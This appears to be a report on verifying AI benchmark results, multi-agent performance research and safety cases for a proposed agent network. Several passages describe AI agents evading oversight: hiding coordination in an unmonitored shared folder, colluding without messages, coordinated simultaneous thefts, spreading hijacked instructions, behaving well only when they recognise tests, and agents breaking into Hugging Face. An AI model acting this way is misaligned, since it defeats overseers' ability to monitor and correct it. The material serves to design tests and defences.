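Everyone who tested HRM could start from the same public files, but people who tested another small developer's model in September 2024 could not be sure what they were testing.

Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. He said he had trained a version of Meta's Llama to detect and correct its own mistakes. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the weights he had released, they scored well below his claims. Shumer blamed a fault in the upload and gave testers a private interface to a model on a server they didn't control. That model scored higher, but still below his claims. Artificial Analysis said it couldn't verify which model was answering, and some users suspected that the public version of the interface was passing their questions to another company's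 model.

The following month Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem reporting that a bug in the benchmarking code had inflated some of the original scores. His explanation implies an honest mistake, which the developers could have found before the announcement by asking an outsider to rerun the test from the released files.

Testers need to know which model they are testing. Through an interface, they see only answers, and the owner can change the model at any time or send difficult questions to a stronger one. If they have the weights, they can run the model on their own machines and publish a hash of the files, so that anyone can later confirm that they have the same model. A good score in Integral AI's sandbox would leave doubt about which model produced it unless the company also let outsiders run the model themselves.

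### ARC Prize's rules for verification

ARC Prize has turned these lessons into rules in its *Official Testing Policy*. A developer who wants a verified score must release the complete solution, not just the weights. The solution must run from start to finish in under 12 hours, without the developer's help, and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize reads the code, then runs it on hidden puzzles.

ARC Prize then compares the hidden score with the public one and accepts a new score only if they differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on the interactive ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the public and hidden puzzles aren't always equally hard. HRM would have passed on ARC-AGI-1, where its scores differed by 8 or 9 points, and just passed on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 5% on the public puzzles and 2% on the hidden ones.

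HRM's ARC-AGI-2 result shows a weakness in the rule. The model lost more than half of its score and would still count as being in good agreement. A model that scored 3% on the public puzzles and zero on the hidden ones would also pass. A fixed limit works well for high scores, but for low ones ARC Prize would also need to check what proportion of its public score a model keeps on the hidden puzzles.

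Three academics from outside ARC Prize review the policy, though they don't check each result. ARC Prize accepts money from AI laboratories but discloses it, and says donors have no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing it. The published rule doesn't mention interests in a laboratory's competitors, which would be relevant to the founders' own company.

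Small developers have no right to a test, but they can post their results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize lightly reviews each entry but normally verifies the scores only of entries it considers extraordinary. It limits its testing partly because its money and staff are limited, and partly because every test on hidden puzzles slightly increases the chance that the puzzles will leak.

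ARC Prize tests commercial interfaces only if they bring in more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with so many paying customers is under pressure to make a model that works in general, not only on one benchmark. The rule is sensible, but it means that only large companies can earn a verified score without showing their code.

Poetiq, a small developer, built a refinement system on top of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and released it for testing. ARC Prize verified a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at $30 per puzzle. The best commercial model at the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq could get its system verified without training a frontier model, because ARC Prize could run the system and a full test of 120 puzzles would cost about $3,600, well below the limit.

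Poetiq's software and Google's model produced the score together. ARC Prize could inspect the software but could use the model only through an interface, so even a fully open entry can depend on a model that nobody outside Google can examine. If Google changed or withdrew the model, others might not be able to reproduce the score.

### The same problems at large companies

GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations so that they still fit in its context window.

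The standard score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals because every system is tested under the same conditions. The higher score is closer to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's full set of tools. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another company's standard score would give Astra an unfair advantage.

The 37-point difference came entirely from the software around the model. This effect is larger than any ARC Prize measured when it analyzed HRM's components, and it raises the same question of which component is responsible for the score. ARC Prize therefore reports the two results separately and states which software was used for each. It also publishes replays of each game so that readers can see how Astra won or lost. A company that reports its own score should disclose at least as much about its set-up.

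ARC Prize declined to test another leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, over data retention. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send hidden puzzles to the company's servers, and a company that stored them might later train on them, even by accident. ARC Prize therefore requires every company to agree not to keep the puzzles.

Companies can have good reason to keep records of what people ask their models, because the records make it much easier to catch a user who splits a dangerous request into many harmless-looking parts. A rule against keeping records, meant to protect a test, can therefore conflict with protecting the public. One solution would be to run a copy of the model on computers that the tester controls and erase the records afterwards, but the company would then have to trust the tester with its most valuable property.

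Until they find a solution, the lack of a verified score is not evidence of how capable Fable 5 is. The same is true of a small company whose entry ARC Prize has no time to check. But millions of people can use a large company's model and form their own opinion, while a start-up with an untested private model has little other evidence to offer.

### What it would take to replicate a design

Kaplan's claim that a network of agents will always be more intelligent than any of its members is specific enough to test in this way. Suppose iQ Company wanted outsiders to test the claim with 50 agents, all running on existing language models.

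The testers would need the code that divides up problems and combines the answers, including the voting rule, and the exact version of every language model. Open weights would be best, because a commercial model might change or disappear before anyone could repeat the test. If iQ had trained any of the agents on its own examples, it would have to release those too, so that testers could check whether the test questions were among them.

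Fifty agents use far more computation than one, and a single agent might do just as well if it could make 50 attempts and pick the most common answer. This is a serious possibility, since TRM gained 10.75 points from a vote among its own answers. The testers should give the best single agent as much computation as the whole network. They should also remove the network's features one at a time. Otherwise, iQ could repeat Sapient's mistake and credit the shared architecture with a gain that came from extra attempts.

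Before the test, iQ and the testers would have to agree on what result would refute the claim. Sapient never said how close an ordinary transformer's score would have to be for the company to stop crediting its own architecture, so its founders can still describe a lead of 5 points as a success. iQ might commit to a lead of at least 5 points over the best single agent. But if both solved about 60% of 400 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. The testers would need roughly 750 tasks to reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

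Independent tests would also need full logs, so that others could look for errors later without paying for another run. ARC Prize publishes models' answers to its public puzzles, along with the time and cost of each. For a network of agents, the logs should include every message, because a high score might come from one strong agent while the others contribute nothing.

None of this would be very expensive. Suppose each agent sends ten messages per task, reading 2,000 tokens (word fragments) and writing 300 for each message. Over 750 tasks, the network would read 750 million tokens and write about 113 million. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the total would be just under $4,000. Running the single agent on an equal budget would double that, and a few ablations might bring the whole study to $25,000. iQ could pay for this, or release the code and let a university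 run the study.

Outsiders could also try to build the network from iQ's patent applications alone. If two teams followed the same 545 pages and built networks that behaved differently, the documents must leave out something important. This test would be slower, but it is the only kind available when the inventor has released no software.

A network that passed the test would have shown that it is good at solving problems. If it were more intelligent than any of its members, people would have more reason to worry about what it might do, and the test would give them no new reason to trust it. ARC Prize can check every puzzle against a known answer, but nobody has a comparable set of answers for testing safety.

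HRM's verified score of 32% is little evidence about safety. The model that ARC Prize tested can only fill in grids of coloured squares, so it would be harmless at any score. Sapient's founders want to scale it up into a general reasoning engine that keeps learning from new experience without being retrained from scratch. As with Integral AI's constantly updating model, Sapient would then have to show that whatever made the engine safe when it was tested was still there.

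## What experiments and incidents show about networks of AI agents

iQ Company has released no network that outsiders can run, so nobody can test whether it is safe. But Kaplan's case for it depends on general claims about groups. He expects a group to outperform each of its members, the members to catch one another's mistakes and misbehaviour, and the whole to stay visible to auditors even if each agent is a black box. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on groups of AI agents, and many of the results bear on these claims.

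### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team that had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and software combined their answers. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. Decentralised teams discussed the problem among themselves, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some discussion. The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks.

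| Task | One agent succeeds | Best type of team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The table shows only the best of four team types for each task, so it makes teams look better than they were overall. On the sixth set, which used a computer's command line, a single agent solved 34.4%, independent teams 35.0% and centralised teams 27.8%. Across all the tasks and types, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

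Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide because it takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted a wall in three turns. When a team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among separate agents, two of the three had nothing useful to do.

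The Minecraft result contradicts Kaplan's claim that the collective will *always* be more intelligent than any component. He could reply that a good network would detect when a task suits one agent and assign it the whole task. Kim, Gu and colleagues built a statistical model that does something similar, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. A network with such a selector would often match its best member, but it would sometimes pick the wrong arrangement.

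The researchers also report that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This would be a problem for networks built from ever better models, but the threshold is uncertain. On office tasks, single agents scored well above 45%, yet decentralised teams still did slightly better. The effect behind the 45% figure was also too uncertain to count as confirmed after the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

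Teams may also have a best size. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried up to nine agents and found that performance with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven. The number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents. By their fitted curve, ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Kaplan envisions millions of participants, so most could never talk to most of the others, and the network's performance would depend heavily on who talks to whom.

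### Extra agents or extra attempts?

Many published gains from teams of AI agents come from comparing a team with one agent that answers once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies using comparisons in which the single agent also gets several attempts. Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over a vote among several separate answers. Across 474 comparisons with single agents given several attempts, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

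One of the nine studies shows the difference especially clearly. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote among five agents that answered separately was right 74.7% of the time. When the same five agents then debated their answers, accuracy fell to 71.5%. The whole gain of about 4.5 points over a single answer therefore came from having five answers, and debate made the gain smaller than voting alone had.

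Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, so the average doesn't describe the whole field, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi acknowledges. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Other work from 2026 had similar results, however. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several linked facts when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times as much computation only tied with one agent.

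Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory. An agent that passes on a summary can't add information about the original evidence, and it may leave some out. A single agent that reads everything avoids this loss. They expect teams to become competitive when one agent can't make good use of everything it is given, for instance because there is too much to read. Kaplan's network might therefore have an advantage on very large problems if its members pass on what they know.

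### What agents keep to themselves

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether AI agents pool their information when they debate, using a puzzle with four candidates. All five agents saw the same four clues, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other clues, which favoured the right one, so together the agents had enough information to solve the puzzle. One agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time, but the five agents were right only 18.2% of the time after debating, compared with 25% for random guessing.

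The agents rarely shared information that only they had. All five mentioned every one of their private clues in just 6% of the puzzles. They also deferred to each other. An agent that had chosen the wrong candidate abandoned that choice 4.4% of the time when the other four had also chosen it, compared with 63% of the time when the others' messages came from unrelated puzzles.

This result is worrying for a design that divides problems among people and agents with different knowledge. But the test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may well share their clues more often. A smaller trial with DeepSeek-R1 14B had even worse results. Its agents never found the right candidate when the clues were split among them, but always did when they saw all the clues. They put 94% of their text into private reasoning, which the other agents didn't see and which an auditor reading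 only the messages between them would also have missed.

A simple model shows when discussion lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a fraction *p* of agents start out right, one round changes that fraction by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Discussion therefore makes the average agent less accurate whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 20% and *b* = 10%, the threshold is about 67%. Agents that start at 80% accuracy fall to 76% after one round. Each wrong agent is twice as likely to change its mind as each right one, but right agents outnumber wrong ones four to one. Real agents probably change their minds more readily when more of the other agents disagree with them, which this model does not include.

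Agreement among agents can also make a wrong answer look trustworthy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test of general knowledge and reasoning, debating agents all settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five answers were produced separately. An auditor who treated unanimity as a sign of safety would be misled about seven times as often when the agents debated.

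### How teams break down

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. Six experts labelled what happened, and their labels agreed closely. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The paper's final version comes with more than 1,600 labelled records. A language model labelled most of them because there were too many for the experts.

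All of these systems had a shared workspace. In iQ's network, agents would have different owners and keep some information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies this kind of arrangement and lists failures that don't arise in a shared workspace. For example, the network may contain an agent with the right skill that no other agent discovers. Cemri and colleagues' list is therefore a useful but incomplete starting point for testing iQ's network.

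Checking helps with honest mistakes. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' experiment, teams whose members checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more. In a centralised team, the coordinator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. These results don't show that agents can police a dishonest agent. Unlike an agent that miscounts a company's revenue, a hostile agent would try to get past the checker by looking for whatever it misses.

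### Do different models make different mistakes?

Policing also depends on the agents making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so 60% of the time in one collection of 71 models and 42% of the time in another of 349. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 33% and 13%.

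Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies. A network built from each company's best model might therefore have less variety than expected.

These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. Answer keys for tests of this kind also contain some mistakes, so two good models that agree on a "wrong" answer may both be right. Neither problem seems large enough to explain all of the agreement between the models.

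The same researchers simulated a job market that gives a better idea of how a group of monitors might behave. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, they would all reject the same applicant only 0.3% of the time (0.75<sup>20</sup>). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, but a hostile agent could benefit from the same pattern, because an action that looks harmless to one monitor will often look harmless to the others.

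Mixing models can make their mistakes less alike without making the group much more accurate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models and found that their errors became less correlated, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams. Those with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated did 2 points better. Mixing models helps most when the added models are also good at the task.

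### PredictWallStreet's record

Kaplan does have experience with a large group that worked. iQ Company says that PredictWallStreet, the forecasting platform it created in 2006, powered more than $2 billion in stock trades and contributed to a top-10 hedge fund performance in 2018. The business was acquired in 2020. Customers evidently used its forecasts to trade real money, which is better evidence that the group worked than a company demonstration would be.

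The $2 billion is the amount traded, not the profit. A $100 million fund that replaced its whole portfolio 20 times would trade that much whether it made or lost money. The ranking is more relevant, but one good year can be luck. In a ranking of 100 funds with no skill, each would have a 10% chance of reaching the top ten in a given year and a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten years. An independent auditor could largely determine whether the forecasts helped by comparing them with prices year by year and measuring how much they added to the fund's other methods.

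Even an excellent forecasting record would be only limited evidence of how a network of AI agents would perform. Share prices soon show whose forecasts to trust, but if a network misjudged an untested drug factory, the mistake might come to light only through a disaster. PredictWallStreet's members also made only forecasts, whereas iQ's agents would take actions.

iQ Company says that it later expanded these early architectures to include AI agents and to solve "arbitrary problems, in any domain". The experiments give a reason for caution even about forecasting with AI agents. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents forecasting a market criticised each other's views until they dropped a minority opinion that was correct. In another, later agents accepted weak evidence from earlier ones and produced a confident forecast.

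PredictWallStreet could still provide useful evidence about safety, because people who trade shares have a reason to submit false forecasts if they think others will act on them. If iQ recorded attempts to manipulate the platform, it could publish how many it detected, how long detection took and what the attempts cost. The experiments on teams lack this kind of real data about dishonest members.

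### What an official log can miss

Kaplan's promise of a transparent network covers the messages that agents send through its common architecture. The experiments on teams measured how well agents do assigned tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would communicate only through that architecture.

Suppose 1,000 agents in such a network can also write to a shared folder that nobody monitors, and half of them use it to plan a theft. Auditors can only read channels they know exist, so the official log might look normal until the money is gone. Finding the folder afterwards could help the auditors work out what happened, but it would be too late to prevent the theft.

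Kaplan could reply, plausibly, that agents with an official way to talk have less need of a secret one, but an agent that wanted to avoid the monitors would still need a secret one.

The actions of the other 500 agents would also matter a great deal. Agents can police each other only if those that notice the plan report or stop it, rather than just staying out of it.

### The case for governing a network

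Some researchers outside iQ also expect general intelligence to come from many agents, and think this could make it easier to control. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that hire each other for different jobs. Using the most powerful model for everything would be expensive, so businesses would buy cheaper specialists and connect them. The network might be able to do things that none of its agents could do alone, possibly before anyone noticed.

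They suggest that such a network might be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because its overseers could regulate what agents do to each other instead of having to understand one mind. Like Kaplan, they want a permanent record of actions and a reputation system. They also describe safeguards that would fill some gaps in his white paper. Every agent would have an identity tied to a verified legal owner, which would make it harder for one person to create a thousand apparently unrelated voters. An agent would have to deposit money before taking on a risky job and would lose it for misbehaving. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market when activity rose suspiciously fast.

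Tomašev and colleagues disagree with Kaplan's view that individual agents can be black boxes. They say their market rules depend on the agents' own properties, so each agent would have to meet standards for alignment, resistance to attack and interpretability before taking part. The evidence supports them, since agents that hide their reasoning, share blind spots or defer to a mistaken majority bring those weaknesses into any network they join.

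They also point out that agents may be able to collude without exchanging messages. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by reacting to each other's prices. A complete log would contain the prices but no agreement, because the algorithms never made one. Auditors would have to look for suspicious patterns in what the agents did.

The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues has not been tested as a whole. It relies on several layers of defence that should fail largely independently, but the layers that use AI monitors may well share the blind spots that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured. It also keeps the network separate from the open internet and requires people to approve important actions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a very capable system might manipulate those people or give them more to approve than they could handle. They also acknowledge that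 every channel through which the network does useful work could let dangerous capabilities out.

### A staged test of iQ's design

iQ could test its main claims on a small network long before building anything superintelligent. Suppose it used 50 agents to run the accounts of an imaginary company, with fake money and no connection to real systems. Before starting, iQ and outside testers would agree on limits such as these:

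| Stage | What the testers do | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| One-agent baseline | Compare the network with its best single agent | The network does not do better |
| Hostile members | Tell 1, then 5, then 10 agents to make forbidden payments | More than 1% of the attempts succeed, or the network blocks more than 5% of proper payments |
| Rising speed | Run the network 10 and then 100 times faster with the same human reviewers | Either limit is exceeded at any speed |
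| Stronger attackers | Give the hostile agents a better model than the others | Either limit is exceeded |

For the first stage, the single agent needs at least as many resources as the network, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi provides a formula for working out how many attempts that allows. Fifty would be far too few. Suppose the 50 agents talk for three rounds, everyone reads everyone else's latest message, and a quarter of the tokens in a single attempt are the answer. By this formula, the discussion uses as many tokens as

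50 × 3 + 2 × 50 × 49 × 0.25 = 1,375

separate attempts. If iQ's network limits who reads what, the number will be lower, but the testers should count the tokens and not the agents.

The second stage needs a control, so the testers should first run the attacks with the policing switched off. If only 2% of the hostile agents' payments would succeed without any policing, blocking 99% of them proves very little. The testers should also let the attackers learn from failed attempts, because a real opponent would. The limit on blocked payments matters because a network could stop every theft by refusing to pay anyone.

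The testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Testing three different numbers of hostile agents at three speeds gives nine combinations, which would take about 2,700 attempts in total. If each attempt costs the same as a task in the earlier estimate for a 50-agent network, this stage and the next would together cost about $14,000, not counting the controls and the testers' wages.

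The third stage tests Kaplan's claim that the network stays safe when people can't keep pace. If each agent sends one message a minute, the network produces 3,000 an hour. Three reviewers who take ten seconds per message can read 36% of them. If the agents send messages ten times as fast, the reviewers can read 3.6%, and at a hundred times as fast, 0.36%. If the agents police each other, the share of forbidden payments that get through should stay about the same as the speed increases. If that share rises as the reviewers fall behind, people were doing more of the policing than Kaplan claims.

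Speed alone doesn't make an agent more intelligent, so the attackers get a better model in the last stage. Kaplan says the network can police agents smarter than people, but the first question is whether it can police agents smarter than its other members.

At every stage, the testers should also watch for communication outside the official log and count it as a failure even if no money goes missing. They could put an unused shared folder within the agents' reach and record whether the agents leave messages there. They should also repeat the test with more agents, since a network of 50 may not behave like one of millions.

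iQ would have to say in advance what it would do if the design failed. Suppose the network blocked the attacks at ten times normal speed but not at a hundred. Kaplan could still offer it as a system that people should run at no more than ten times normal speed, but he would have to withdraw the claim that it is safe at any speed.

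## Safety cases and outside audits

If a 50-agent version of iQ's network passed every stage of a test with fake money, the company would still have to explain why those results showed that a larger network, connected to real bank accounts, was safe enough to switch on. Engineers in other dangerous industries write this explanation as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare have since taken it up.

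The idea of using safety cases for advanced AI dates mainly from 2024. That March, *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, set out how a developer could argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute then started its own research programme, which it describes in *Safety cases at AISI*.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case begins with a top claim, which the developer splits into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which the institute wrote with the Centre for the Governance of AI, does this for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that releasing a model doesn't pose unacceptable cyber risk. One sub-claim is that the model wouldn't give attackers significant help with ordinary attacks, even without safeguards. Another is that the model poses no risk of new kinds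 of attack. The paper is only a template, so a developer has to fill in the results.

To support the first sub-claim, the developer lists ways an attacker might use the model and tests the model on a safe substitute for each, such as finding a weakness in a practice system. The case must also state its assumptions, such as that the testers got the model's best performance and that nobody will soon build software that makes the model much better at these tasks.

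A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. The developer can answer it with evidence, change the system, or leave it visibly unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a worked case about a company called RobotCorp. One was that there was no evidence for a claim that two forms of oversight were equivalent, and the claim was withdrawn. Another is that two claims depend on the same testing method, so a flaw in the method would undermine both.

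Clymer and his co-authors sort the arguments a developer might use into four types, which they compare to reasons for believing a diamond won't be stolen. The potential robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). Kaplan can't argue that a superintelligence is unable to cause harm, but his design draws on the other three types. Agents that police each other are a form of control, and voting on values is meant to make the network trustworthy. Once the agents think too fast for people to follow, people would have to defer to some agents' judgement of the rest. Deference works only if the developer has already shown that those agents are honest and competent, so it can't replace the other arguments.

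### How doubts add up

A long argument can be weak even if every step looks strong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which must hold. Being 95% confident that all seven hold requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence falls to about 70%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components.

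The calculation assumes that the doubts are independent and that no component has a backup. If two independent arguments for the same claim are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%. This wouldn't apply to RobotCorp's two claims, because they share a testing method.

The probabilities in a safety case are also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate them, which makes the estimates easier for others to reproduce. But the models can make the same mistake every time. Their more useful advice is to bring in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the case, since developers tend to overlook weaknesses in their own systems.

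### Paper safety

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI could become "paper safety". They object that most published work is about whether a finished model is safe to release, with little about how the developer built it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing only confirms some of them. A safety case should therefore start before the system exists and continue until its owner retires it.

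This criticism supports Kaplan's view that safety has to be designed in. It also means that iQ can start a safety case before its network is finished. The company could already publish the hazards it has identified, the design decision that addresses each one, and the doubts it hasn't resolved.

Clymer and his co-authors also propose that a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Whether or not the result is called a risk case, somebody needs to be paid to argue against the developer. Nobody was paid to do this for the Nimrod's safety case, which might have been better if someone had been.

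### The safety case that iQ's network would need

Suppose iQ wanted to let the 50-agent network run a real company's accounts for a year. A suitable top claim would be that the chance of an unauthorised payment above $10,000 during that year is below 1%. The table follows the six steps in *Safety Cases* and marks the missing evidence.

| Step | What iQ would have to show | Public evidence so far |
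|---|---|---|
| Define the system | Which models, software and people it includes, and what they can access | A general description, but no specification of a working network |
| List unacceptable outcomes | Every kind of payment, data leak or other harm that the design must prevent | Missing from the white paper |
| Justify the assumptions | Each voter is a separate person, and nobody can alter the log or change a model unnoticed | Descriptions of a blockchain and reputation scores, without test results |
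| Divide it into parts | Which small groups of agents and monitors can be tested separately | Missing |
| Assess each part | No agent or small group can make a forbidden payment by itself | Missing, though a payment gateway could make part of this provable |
| Assess the parts together | Agents can't evade the controls by cooperating, even as their values change | Missing; experiments by others show that agents share blind spots |

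The last row is the hardest to fill. Suppose the company shuts the whole network down as soon as it catches one agent attempting a theft. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that someone catches it. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and an agent tries again. If these chances stay the same, the probability that a theft succeeds before anyone catches an attempt is

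*s* / (*s* + *c*)

With *s* = 1% and *c* = 49%, this is 2%. But if all 50 agents make one attempt at the same moment, nobody can shut the network down after the first. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. Clymer and his co-authors call this kind of coordinated attack a "blitzkrieg". Evidence that the network can handle one bad agent at a time would therefore be weak evidence that it can handle many at once. The agents might also learn from failed attempts, which would raise *s*.

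The paper suggests several ways to study a large group of agents. A developer could measure how the group's dangerous abilities grow as it expands from 10 agents to 100 and then 1,000, or estimate how many secret messages the agents could exchange before a monitor detected them. The developer would also have to consider how a harmful instruction might spread. One hijacked agent could pass it to others, which could pass it on again, and the monitors might detect nothing unusual until most of the network had received it. iQ could test for this by planting a harmless instruction in one agent and counting how many others adopt it.

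### What larger companies have set aside

Google DeepMind is much better equipped than iQ to write such a case but claims less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers systems up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves goals that drift over time and new risks from superintelligence to future work. It also sets aside harms from interactions among many people or AI systems when no single one is at fault.

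iQ's design involves all three. Kaplan proposes a superintelligence, made of many interacting agents, whose values he concedes may change. DeepMind's caution doesn't prove him wrong, but he would have to explain how he solved problems that its researchers left for later. The AI Security Institute likewise says that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than today's. It wrote this in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but the research problems it listed remain difficult. They include whether people can supervise systems smarter than themselves.

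The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the 2025 edition, the institute looked for each company's plan to align or control very advanced AI. None of the seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published a plan with a numerical estimate of its chance of success. The institute found no strategy document from two of them, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

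Anthropic's entry includes a proposal by one of its researchers, Sam Bowman, to surround early AGI systems with many largely independent safeguards and fix problems as they appear. Bowman admits that this approach mostly gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, which would make a strong safety case hard to write. None of the seven companies had published an estimate of its own chance of success. A small company could publish one, but it would be only as credible as the evidence behind it.

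OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It concluded that isolation alone wasn't enough after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's process is now closer to the one Feakins and colleagues want, because the safety argument begins before the model is finished.

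### How many clean tests are enough?

If a system completes *n* test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 such runs, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

The earlier estimate for a 50-agent network put the cost of a task at about $5, so 3 million runs would cost roughly $15 million. A network that passed every run could still fail about once a day if it handled a million tasks a day. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If the developer fixes the fault, the tester has a new system and should start counting again.

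The runs also have to be independent. A tester might reach 3,000 runs by giving the network 100 different tasks 30 times each. If success depends almost entirely on the task, the runs amount to about 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%.

Even independent tests can't cover situations the tester left out. Suppose the network will spend 1% of its time using a new banking tool that the test didn't include. If it fails every time it uses that tool, its overall failure rate is 1%, ten times the limit that 3,000 clean runs seemed to establish. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing the network gradually, first to a few customers with small accounts. But agents waiting for a larger opportunity would also behave well during a gradual release.

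### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well be better at this.

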